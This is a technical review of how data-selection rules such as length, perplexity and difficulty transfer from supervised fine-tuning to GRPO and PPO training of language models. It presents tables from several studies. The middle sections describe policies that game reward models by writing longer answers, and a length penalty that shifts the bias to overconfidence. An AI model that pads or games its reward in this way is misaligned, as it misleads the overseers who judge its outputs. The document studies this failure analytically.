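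In GRPO the length rule scored higher on four tests and lower on three, and a single test supplied almost three-quarters of its total gain. A gain of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when the same trained models were tested again, scores on sets of 30 problems varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points. If the standard deviation on each of the seven tests is one point, the difference between two seven-test averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, before counting variation between training runs.

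### What the rule was allowed to choose

The first and last rows of the table differ in the model, the training method and what the rule ranks. In SFT, the rule ranks whole examples, so it can fill the subset with problems that need long solutions. In GRPO, it ranks correct rollouts for the same problem, so it can't change which problems the policy is trained on.

Li and colleagues ran the rejection fine-tuning stage in two ways, choosing either a fixed number of answers for each problem or the same total number from one large pool of correct answers.

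| Answers kept | Random | Longest | Highest HES | Lowest HES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per problem | 28.92 | 28.80 | 30.10 | 27.25 |
| 4 per problem | 28.64 | 28.80 | 30.20 | 27.61 |
| 8 per problem | 29.33 | 29.54 | 30.13 | 27.97 |
| Same total as 2, from one pool | 26.33 | 27.05 | 28.44 | 10.85 |
| Same total as 4, from one pool | 28.33 | 27.05 | 28.59 | 12.43 |
| Same total as 8, from one pool | 28.27 | 29.39 | 29.91 | 15.59 |

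Keeping the two lowest-scoring answers to each problem lowered performance by less than two points compared with random selection. Choosing the same number of low-scoring answers from a single pool across all problems lowered it by more than 15. The model and the loss were the same, so most of the drop came from which problems the subset covered. A pooled rule can take dozens of short answers to easy problems and skip the hard ones.

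The fairest supervised counterpart to the GRPO experiment is therefore selecting among answers to the same problem. There the length rule's gains were −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2 points, no better than its 0.6-point gain in GRPO. In this comparison, the rule did no worse in GRPO than in supervised training. It had little effect whenever it was used only to select among correct answers to one problem.

In the figures for length, the rows for two and four answers per problem are identical on every test, and so are the corresponding rows for the pool. This is probably a reporting error, because two separately trained models would hardly ever get the same results on every test. The rows for eight answers are not affected.

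The room for improvement also differed between the stages. In SFT, training on all the examples scored 8.0 points higher than training on a random fifth. In GRPO, using all the rollouts scored only 0.8 points higher than using a random half. The length rule recovered 65% of the gap in SFT and 69% in GRPO. The second percentage is the ratio of two small, noisy numbers, and HES shows that a subset can score higher than the full set. Even so, the length rule's gains of 5.2 points in SFT and 0.6 in GRPO aren't directly comparable, because it had much less room to improve in GRPO.

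The gap between training on a random subset and training on the full set differs partly because the models differ. Qwen3-8B-Base had not yet had this kind of fine-tuning, whereas the other two had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model's solutions. When Li and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ordinary SFT on another dataset, training on a random fifth gave a score of 28.9 and training on the full set gave 29.1, a gap of only 0.2 points without any reinforcement learning.

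### Why random wrong answers worked best

The choice of wrong rollouts determines which mistakes the policy learns to avoid. When combined with the highest-HES correct rollouts, a random sample of wrong ones gave a score of 19.26, while the wrong ones with the lowest HES gave 17.28. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. A random sample contains many kinds of mistake, whereas the lowest-HES sample probably consists mostly of short, confident ones. A policy trained on that sample would get little correction for long derivations that go wrong near the end.

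Pairing high-HES correct answers with low-HES wrong ones could also do harm by pushing the policy towards long, uncertain answers in general, because the two groups would differ in uncertainty and length as well as in correctness.

The evidence for choosing incorrect rollouts at random is weak, though. When the correct rollouts were random too, random selection scored only 0.1 points higher than choosing the incorrect rollouts with the lowest HES. Li and colleagues tested no other alternative, such as the longest incorrect rollouts or those with the highest HES.

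### Filtering demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Developers often run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. They may want to know whether the effect of filtering the SFT demonstrations lasts through reinforcement learning, even though the filter isn't applied to the reinforcement learning prompts. This is a different question from transfer, because a filter could have a lasting benefit when applied to demonstrations and still be useless for choosing prompts.

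In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and let it enlarge part of an image or run Python code. (They are not the team that developed IIF.) The 2,000 demonstrations included 1,500 with at least four tool calls each, often with little reasoning before a call. Hu and colleagues ranked these 1,500 by the average number of reasoning tokens before each call and kept the highest, along with some demonstrations that used no tools. The 320 demonstrations they kept contained about a quarter of the original training tokens.

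They trained on this subset for four passes, so the model saw about as many tokens as in one pass through the full set. Every model then received the same 32 GRPO updates, which rewarded only correct final answers. The random control contained the same number of demonstrations of each type and the same token totals, and was also used for four passes. A second random control also roughly matched the filtered subset's data sources, number of tool calls and total length.

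| Demonstrations used in SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.24 |
| Most reasoning per tool call | 69.75 |
| Random, same number of tokens | 66.67 |
| Random, similar composition too | 68.39 |
| Most reasoning in total | 65.15 |

The filtered subset beat a random subset matched for token count by 3.1 points, but more than half of that lead disappeared when the random subset had a similar composition. Ranking by total reasoning, which is closer to the usual length rule, did worse than random selection. A demonstration with many poorly explained calls can still have a high total.

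Hu and colleagues also deleted about half of the reasoning before each call and left the rest of the demonstration unchanged. On a larger filtered subset of 720, this lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 65.9%, even though they doubled the number of passes to make up for the missing reasoning tokens. The reasoning therefore seems to help, though cutting sentences from the middle of an argument also makes it less coherent.

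After GRPO, the model trained on all the demonstrations scored 2.7 points lower with tools available than without them, while the filtered model scored 1.2 points higher with tools. Without tools, the two were about equal. According to an AI judge, the filtered model more often correctly used the results its code returned, and it already did so after SFT. On ChartQA, a test about charts, making tools available raised the filtered model's score by one point, even though it used a tool on only 0.6% of questions. Some of that rise must come from something other than better tool use, perhaps the different instructions in the prompt.

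Across three training seeds, the filtered subset beat the full set by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 in the first run. The random controls had one run each. Hu and colleagues do not report the filtered model's accuracy immediately after SFT, so it is unclear whether the filter's effect grew or shrank during GRPO.

Their paper includes a simplified model of what GRPO does to such a lead. If A is the policy's accuracy on a question, it changes as

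$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A(1-A),$$

which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by eᵗ after training time t. Two policies that start at 40% and 50% reach 83% and 88% at t = 2, and 97.3% and 98.2% at t = 4. The better one stays ahead, but the lead falls from ten points to five and then to less than one. Something similar happened when Hu and colleagues compared three unfiltered sets of demonstrations with different numbers of tool calls. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 59% after SFT and from 66% to 68% after GRPO.

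Real training does not always preserve the order. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on the shortest, the longest or random solutions and then ran GRPO on mathematics problems. The shortest solutions improved the model faster than random ones during SFT but left it significantly worse after GRPO. The simplified model cannot reproduce this result because it treats every possible answer separately, so learning from one never affects another.

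Kang and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts predicts accuracy after GRPO better than ordinary accuracy after SFT does. Across differently selected SFT sets, the rank correlations for the Mistral model were 0.98 and 0.70, respectively. A developer who compares filters only by accuracy after SFT could easily choose one that gives worse results after GRPO.

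### One model and one set of prompts

The study closest to a clean test of transfer selects data by difficulty. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems by rejection fine-tuning and by GRPO, with the same prompts and checker and three seeds for each combination. One comparison was between 100 prompts of mixed difficulty and 100 easy ones. The other kept only the 73 mixed prompts that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

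| Difference in accuracy | Rejection fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed minus easy prompts | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| Filtered minus all mixed prompts | −2.7 | −1.0 |

Both differences have the same sign in both kinds of training. But Chaudhry had decided in advance to count a difference only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds and had the same sign on a harder test. Only the 3.7-point gain met both conditions. The GRPO gain was larger, but the runs on easy prompts varied too much, and the sign reversed on the harder test, where many answers hit the token limit. Even the 3.7-point gain is not much larger than the 2.3-point change Chaudhry saw when testing the same model on another machine.

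The study also has no random subset of 73 prompts, so the second comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having fewer prompts. Rejection fine-tuning uses the model's own answers, so it can't show how much a rule helps by selecting good stored answers.

### A design that would settle transfer

A direct test would run SFT and GRPO from the same starting model and the same pool of problems. Each problem would need a worked solution for SFT and a final answer that a program can check for GRPO. OpenR1-Math-220k, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues used for SFT, has two to four solutions per problem, most of them verified by a program. Each rule would score the stored solutions once and pick a set of problems. SFT would then train on those problems with their solutions, and GRPO on the problems alone.

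A rule would transfer if it beat random selection in both SFT and GRPO. Each seed should use a new random subset so that one lucky draw does not decide the result, and SFT should have a second random control with the same number of tokens as the selected data. A third set of runs could use rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. If a gain seen in SFT disappeared there, it had come from the stored solutions. If it disappeared only in GRPO, the change of objective would be the more likely cause.

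The number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. With n runs per subset and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the standard error of a gain is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n},$$

and that of the difference between the SFT gain and the GRPO gain is 2σ/√n. If σ is one point, three seeds would easily detect a fall from 5.2 to 0.6, since the standard error of that fall would be about 1.2. Showing that the remaining 0.6 differs from zero would take about 25.

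Scores may vary by more than one point between training seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the training seed moved scores about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-item test. Small tests add more noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 varied by up to 15% across 20 evaluation seeds. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), a selection method kept its lead across five seeds on six tests, but on AIME 2024 and another small competition test, the spread between seeds was about as large as the lead. The main result should therefore come from tests with hundreds of problems.

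The test would need 40 runs to cover four subsets (PPL-Top, PPL-Middle, longest and random), two kinds of training and five seeds, plus the token-matched controls. Chaudhry kept a whole study to 253 GPU-hours, including 27 runs to tune the fine-tuning baseline, by training a small set of added weights instead of the full model. A first version of the test on that scale would take less compute than LIMR needed to select a single subset for Qwen3-4B.

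## Length as a filter and length as something the reward pays for

In SFT, a developer who keeps the longest answers also roughly sets the length of the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the answers, so a length filter selects on a property that changes during training. A reward model may score long answers higher, and the GRPO loss can favour some lengths even when a program checks the answers.

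### How much of PPO's gain was length

Researchers knew early on that RLHF makes answers longer, but most treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets of paired answers. WebGPT has general questions with long answers, and people picked the better answer in each pair. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange, and upvotes determined which answer was preferred. RLCD has conversations for which a model wrote both answers, using prompts that made one worse.

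| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT: standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO rewarded for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

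The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so they do not merely reflect that some questions need longer answers.

To compare answers of similar length, Singhal and colleagues sorted them by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the average reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, almost none of PPO's reward gain remained. They say the gain disappears on RLCD too, but about a quarter of it remained. On Stack, more than half remained, perhaps because the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so lengthening them could add little reward.

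This comparison uses the reward model's scores, not people's judgements, so it cannot rule out that the answers improved. On WebGPT and Stack, the answers before and after PPO also overlapped little in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the WebGPT answers shorter. With this penalty, the shares left at equal length were 15%, 57% and 19%.

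They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The target length L is 156 tokens on WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. Training with this reward produced nearly the same win rates as training with the learned reward models. Language models that imitate human preferences judged the answers, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour long answers.

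A judge's preference for length can't fully explain the win rates, though. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48%. Training for length must also have changed the content of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages repetitive padding, so adding detail becomes the easier way to lengthen an answer. Without that penalty, answers on RLCD grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

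### Changes to PPO and to the reward model

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop answers from growing longer by changing PPO. They strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and replaced overlong rollouts with others from the batch. On WebGPT, the runs that trained successfully with these changes cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, and the resulting policies won 45% to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On RLCD, the win rates were only 41% to 44%. In every successful run, the answers were still longer than before PPO. Penalising length and replacing long rollouts each failed to raise the reward in two of the three settings.

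Changing the reward model's training data had a larger effect, at least on Stack. The longer answer was preferred in 59.6% of the original pairs. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and PPO then shortened the answers from 203 tokens to 148. The resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO, although the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70% to 61.9%.

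The same balancing failed on RLCD, where the correlation stayed at 0.62, and on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that they learned little from most pairs. The models made confident predictions mainly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

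By contrast, the scores of a reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. This makes sense, since a short refusal is often harmless. Whether PPO lengthens answers therefore depends on what the reward model has learned to score.

### Length in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four newer ones that rank much higher on a standard benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they collected a short correct answer, an incorrect answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The short correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one.

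| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model strongly favoured long answers, while the newer ones favoured short answers, sometimes even when the short answer was wrong and the long one was right. Fein and colleagues think the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. The language model used to pad the answers may also have introduced errors into some of them. But removing the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones restored most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models, so length itself must have caused much of the penalty.

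Among the newer models, the three from Skywork still tended to give slightly higher rewards to longer answers on open-ended instructions. Across 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.07 to 0.13 for these models and −0.06 for the AllenAI model, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. However, the correlation for the DeBERTa model was only 0.17 on the same test, so part of the difference comes from the prompts and answers rather than from better reward models.

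A weak correlation may still matter, because reinforcement learning amplifies small differences in reward. Fein and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, but did not train a policy with them.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a model with a length penalty, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and GRPO as the algorithm. They subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four seeds. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither the overconfidence nor the fall in accuracy occurred without the penalty. Penalising length in this way may therefore only move the problem to another feature that the reward model favours.

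### From a length filter to a longer policy

These results suggest how a length filter could lose its value in RLHF. The explanation has several steps, and some are better supported than others.

1. The filter makes answers longer before reinforcement learning starts. The SFT studies support this for demonstrations. Whether longer prompts also lead to longer rollouts is conjecture.
2. The reward model pays for more length. Singhal and colleagues showed this in their three settings, but it does not hold for every reward model.
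3. The policy's answers grow longer. Standard PPO had this effect in all three settings.
4. Quality does not improve to match. The evidence is partial, since reward hardly rose at equal length on WebGPT, but nobody asked people to compare answers of equal length.
5. Starting from a length-filtered model makes the result worse than starting from a model trained on random demonstrations. This is conjecture, because Singhal and colleagues used ordinary SFT models as their starting points.

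The RLHF objective gives some reason to expect the filter's effect to persist. Lamparth and colleagues give the policy that maximises it as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the long one scores 0.1 points higher than the short one. With τ = 0.04, the standard setting of Singhal and colleagues, the odds of the long answer rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. If the starting model writes the long answer 20% of the time, the optimal policy writes it 75% of the time. If a length filter first raises the starting share to 50%, the optimal share is 92%. With their stronger penalty, τ = 0.12, these optimal shares fall to 37% and 70%. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the example shows how a small preference for length can have a large effect, and why a stronger penalty reduces it.

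The filter could also have the opposite effect. If the starting model already writes answers near the length limit, PPO can't increase the reward much by lengthening them, so further gains may have to come from improving something else, as perhaps happened on Stack. Running PPO from two starting models, one fine-tuned on the longest demonstrations and the other on random ones, would show which effect is stronger.

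None of this explains why the length rule usually lost to random selection in GRPO on mathematics, where no reward model was involved.

### Long wrong answers in GRPO

With checked answers, the loss can still affect length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this gives each token in a long answer less weight than each token in a short one. Leaving aside clipping and the division by group size, the weight of a token in rollout i is

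$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}, \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{C}.$$

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in the rollout. The corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant C, such as the maximum answer length, instead of |y_i|. It also no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

In a group of four rollouts, two right and two wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, GRPO gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. It therefore penalizes each token of the long answer a tenth as much, even though both answers are equally wrong. With C = 1,000, Dr. GRPO gives every token in both answers a weight of −0.0005. The long answer then receives ten times the total penalty of the short one, whereas under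 GRPO the totals are equal.

Because GRPO divides by answer length, it favours long answers among the wrong ones. Among right answers it favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive weight. These effects change the average length in opposite directions, so the formula alone does not determine whether answers grow overall.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers got longer as the reward rose in both runs, so some of the added length probably reflects useful reasoning. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy. The two methods differ in both divisions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging within each answer.

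Other experiments have produced consistent results, though the effects can be small. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on both correct and incorrect answers gave longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened the average wrong answer from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers still averaged 212. The test used only 100 school problems, and the model may have failed on different ones before and after training. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on correct answers with training on wrong ones, and finds that the performance trends stay the same with the corrected loss. The bias therefore seems to affect answer length more than accuracy.

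Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in five open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, although the PPO objective does not require it. Some of the lengthening that Singhal and colleagues observed may therefore have come from the code rather than the reward models. The code can't explain all of it, because the harmlessness reward did not lengthen answers and the balanced reward model on Stack shortened them.

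A length filter could make this bias matter more if it selected problems on which the policy writes long wrong answers. None of these studies tests that combination.

### Selecting by the policy's current length

Length can also be a useful selection signal in reinforcement learning if it is measured on the current policy's responses. *LSPO* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025) selects prompts this way during training. At each step, the policy generates eight rollouts for each of many prompts. LSPO drops the prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, then ranks the rest by average rollout length. It keeps the shortest 30% and those between the 65th and 95th percentiles, and repeats the process until the batch is full.

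The length of a stored answer is fixed, but the average length of the policy's rollouts changes during training. The stored answer to "What is 17 × 23?" is "391". An untrained policy might take 900 tokens to work it out, and the same policy might need only 60 later in training. A filter on stored answers would always rank this problem among the shortest, while LSPO would rank it among the longest at first and among the shortest later. LSPO's ranking reflects how the policy currently handles the problem, including how hard the problem is for the policy, since shorter rollouts in these experiments were more often correct.

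Chen and colleagues argue that both extremes of length are worth training on. Short rollouts are examples of confident, efficient reasoning, while long ones come from problems the policy still struggles with and could learn to answer more concisely. They exclude the longest 5% because keeping those prompts made results worse.

LSPO was tested with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, in runs of 24 hours each. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the average score over three mathematics tests from 37.5 to 38.7 with GRPO, from 37.9 to 38.6 with DAPO and from 38.5 to 39.2 with GSPO. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gains were 1.1, 0.9 and 2.4 points respectively. DAPO gives every token in a group the same weight, so LSPO's gains do not depend on GRPO's averaging within each answer.

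LSPO refills each batch to its usual size, so training without the length filter is the random baseline. Chen and colleagues compared this baseline with several length ranges for the filter, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO.

| Prompts kept, by average rollout length | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (no length filter) | 37.9 |
| Shortest 60% | 37.7 |
| Middle 60% | 37.3 |
| Longest 60% | 37.6 |
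| Shortest 30%, and 60th to 90th percentile | 37.8 |
| Shortest 30%, and 65th to 95th percentile (LSPO) | 38.6 |

The middle range did worst of these, but only 0.6 points below no filter. Keeping the longest 60% didn't help either, so LSPO's results don't support the usual length rule, even when length is measured on the policy's own responses. A version with cut-offs based on token counts instead of percentiles scored even lower, at 36.8, partly because it needed many more rounds of sampling and so completed fewer training steps.

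The gain from keeping both extremes is sensitive to the exact percentiles. Moving the upper range down by five percentiles lowered the score from 38.6 to 37.8, about the same as with no filter. Chen and colleagues don't explain why such a small shift matters so much, and they don't report how much scores vary between training runs. The gains across six combinations of model and algorithm are better evidence than this one comparison, although LSPO used the same percentiles in all six, and those percentiles scored best on the same three tests.

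The reward in all these runs also penalised answers close to the length limit, which was 2,048 tokens in the main experiments. The filter might work differently without that penalty. LSPO also has to generate rollouts before it can discard a prompt, which increased the compute used for generation by roughly 60%.

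## Why a score on fixed text may not predict what reinforcement learning can learn

SFT and reinforcement learning update a model through almost the same formula. They differ in whose text they use and in one multiplier, the advantage. A perplexity or length score on stored text measures neither directly, so a score that works well for choosing SFT data can work poorly for GRPO.

### The same gradient with a different multiplier

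At each position, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. Write z_j for the logit of token j, p_j for its probability, and k for the token that comes next in the stored answer. The SFT loss at this position is −log p_k, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = k],$$

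where the last term is 1 for the stored token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore the predicted distribution minus the correct token, and training moves the logits the opposite way. If the model gave the stored token a probability of 0.9, the push on its logit is 0.1. If the model gave it 0.1, the push is 0.9. Perplexity is high when many stored tokens had low probabilities, so it tracks the size of these pushes.

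Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how much a model learns from a text. When a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its negative log-probability doubles, but the training push on its logit, which is one minus the probability, grows only from 0.99 to 0.9999. A misprint also gets a low probability, so a large push can teach the model something false. The size of the change in the model's parameters also depends on how those parameters produce the logits.

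In reinforcement learning, k is a token that the policy itself wrote. Leaving aside clipping and averaging over tokens, the push on the logits is

$$A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j = k] - p_j\big),$$

where A is the rollout's advantage. With A = 1 and the stored answer in place of the rollout, this is the SFT update. Take again the group in which two of eight rollouts are right, with advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. A token with probability 0.1 gets a push of +1.56 in a right rollout and −0.52 in a wrong one. If all eight rollouts have the same reward, A is zero and so is the push, whether the token had a probability of 0.1 or 0.9.

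The tokens of the stored answer appear nowhere in this formula, so their perplexity does not affect the update. The perplexity of the policy's own rollouts still matters. *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the length-adjusted size of the GRPO gradient for many prompts. Among prompts of similar difficulty, the gradient was larger when the policy's answers had higher entropy. Among prompts of similar entropy, it was largest at intermediate difficulty.

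In *IRDS*, Li and colleagues had each model write one greedy answer to every problem, then computed the gradient that SFT on this answer would produce. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average size of this gradient rose from 7.4 on problems where all eight sampled rollouts had failed to 11.1 where all eight had succeeded. The SFT gradient was therefore largest on problems from which GRPO would have learned nothing, many of them short and easy. The comparison uses the model's own answers, so it doesn't show how gradients on stored answers would behave.

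### Eight rollouts and two kinds of silence

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that all eight rollouts receive the same verdict is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight independent answers will be all right or all wrong, and so give no learning signal when rewards are compared within the group, with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8. This is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 66% at p = 0.95. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the policy solves one time in ten produces as many groups with no signal as one it solves nine times in ten.

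Two problems might both have the stored answer 391, one asking for 17 × 23 and the other a competition problem about counting arrangements. A model that has to answer without any working may give 391 the same low probability in both cases, so the two stored answers have the same perplexity. SFT on these bare answers would change the model about equally for each. But a policy that writes out its working might solve the multiplication 95% of the time and the competition problem half the time. In GRPO, about a third of the groups for the multiplication would then carry a signal, compared with 99% of the groups for the competition problem. A third problem with the same answer and perplexity might be so hard that the policy solves it once in a thousand attempts, and 99% of its groups would carry no signal. PPL-Top and PPL-Middle can't distinguish these three problems.

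The training recipe in *IRDS* includes a small penalty for drifting from the starting model and a small reward for entropy. These terms move the policy slightly even when all eight rollouts agree, but they contain no information about which answers are right.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

If a rollout is correct with probability p, its 0/1 reward has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0475 at 0.95. If GRPO only subtracted the group's mean reward, the average squared advantage in a group would equal the variance of its rewards, and nearly solved problems would have little influence. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage the same for every group that contains both correct and incorrect rollouts.

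In a group with four right answers and four wrong ones, the advantages are ±0.5 before division by the group's standard deviation and ±1 after it. With seven right and one wrong, they are +0.125 and −0.875 before division, and +0.38 and −2.65 after it. Division makes the average squared advantage exactly 1 in both groups, so a single failure on a nearly solved problem gets a very large weight.

Averaging over all the groups that a problem might produce, including the silent ones, gives these values:

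| Success rate | Silent groups | Squared advantage with division | Squared advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 10.0% | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 0.34 | 0.04 |

When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a problem at p = 0.5 provides about three times as much signal by this measure as one at p = 0.95. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, it provides more than five times as much. Choosing problems of the right difficulty should therefore matter more without the division. Even with it, problems that the model almost always or almost never solves are a poor use of rollouts, because the rewards within a group are often identical and so provide no signal.

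### PPO and continuous rewards

PPO compares a rollout's reward with the value function's estimate instead of with the rewards of other rollouts, so it can still get a learning signal when every rollout earns the same reward. If the value function predicts a reward of 0.9 and the answer is right, the advantage is +0.1, even if every other attempt at the problem is right too. This signal shrinks as the estimates improve. On a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time, an accurate value function gives right answers an advantage of only +0.05.

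With a learned reward model, rewards are continuous, so two answers almost never score exactly the same and a prompt has no success rate that could be 0 or 1. A rollout that scores 2.1 when the value function predicted 1.8 has an advantage of +0.3. A prompt is then a poor choice if the scores hardly vary, or if they vary because the reward model scores the answers incorrectly. The argument about silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, therefore applies to GRPO with checked answers but can't simply be carried over to RLHF.

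GRPO can also use a reward model, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies small differences in score. If four rollouts score 0.70 and four score 0.71, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. This produces a full-sized update from a difference that may be only noise in the reward model.

### Difficulty matched to the policy

Tang and colleagues offer this difference between objectives as "one possible reason" why the perplexity rules gained so little in their experiments. They argue that SFT maximises the likelihood of the target text, so perplexity is a natural indicator of an item's difficulty, but reinforcement learning maximises reward, so a prompt's difficulty has to match what the model can currently do. They don't test this explanation on the perplexity rules, which would require the success rates of the problems that PPL-Top and PPL-Middle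 selected, and they don't report those rates.

They do show that success rate matters. Random samples from their pool had a U-shaped distribution of difficulty, with many problems that the model always solved or never solved. Sampling equally from every level of difficulty worked better than random sampling, and favouring the middle levels worked best. Removing the difficulty step from their full method lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 50.9 to 47.8, while removing the step that thins out similar problems lowered it only to 50.0.

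Compared with problems centred on a success rate of 0.5, those centred on 0.75 led to a lower final score, while those centred on 0.25 led to a slightly higher one but made training take longer. The formula for silent groups gives the same value for 0.25 and 0.75, so it can't explain this difference by itself. A likely explanation is that training raises success rates, so a problem that starts at 0.25 passes through the most useful range as the policy improves, while one that starts at 0.75 soon leaves it.

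### Hard problems without mixed results

A more direct test comes from removing parts of the selection method in *IRDS*. The method uses eight rollouts per problem to compute two weights. Since eight failures don't prove that the success rate P is zero, Li and colleagues average over all the success rates that could have produced the observed count:

$$d = \mathbb{E}[-\log P], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}[P(1-P)].$$

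Over eight attempts at a problem, the difficulty weight d is 2.83 for no successes, 0.75 for four and 0.11 for eight. The mixed-success weight r is 0.227 for four successes and 0.082 for none or eight. Selection by d alone is therefore weighted strongly towards problems the model never solves, while selection by r is weighted towards those it solves about half the time.

The scores below are for models trained on 20% of the pool, with the rest of the selection method unchanged.

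| Model | Random | Both weights | Mixed success only | Difficulty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.5 | 54.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 18.5 |

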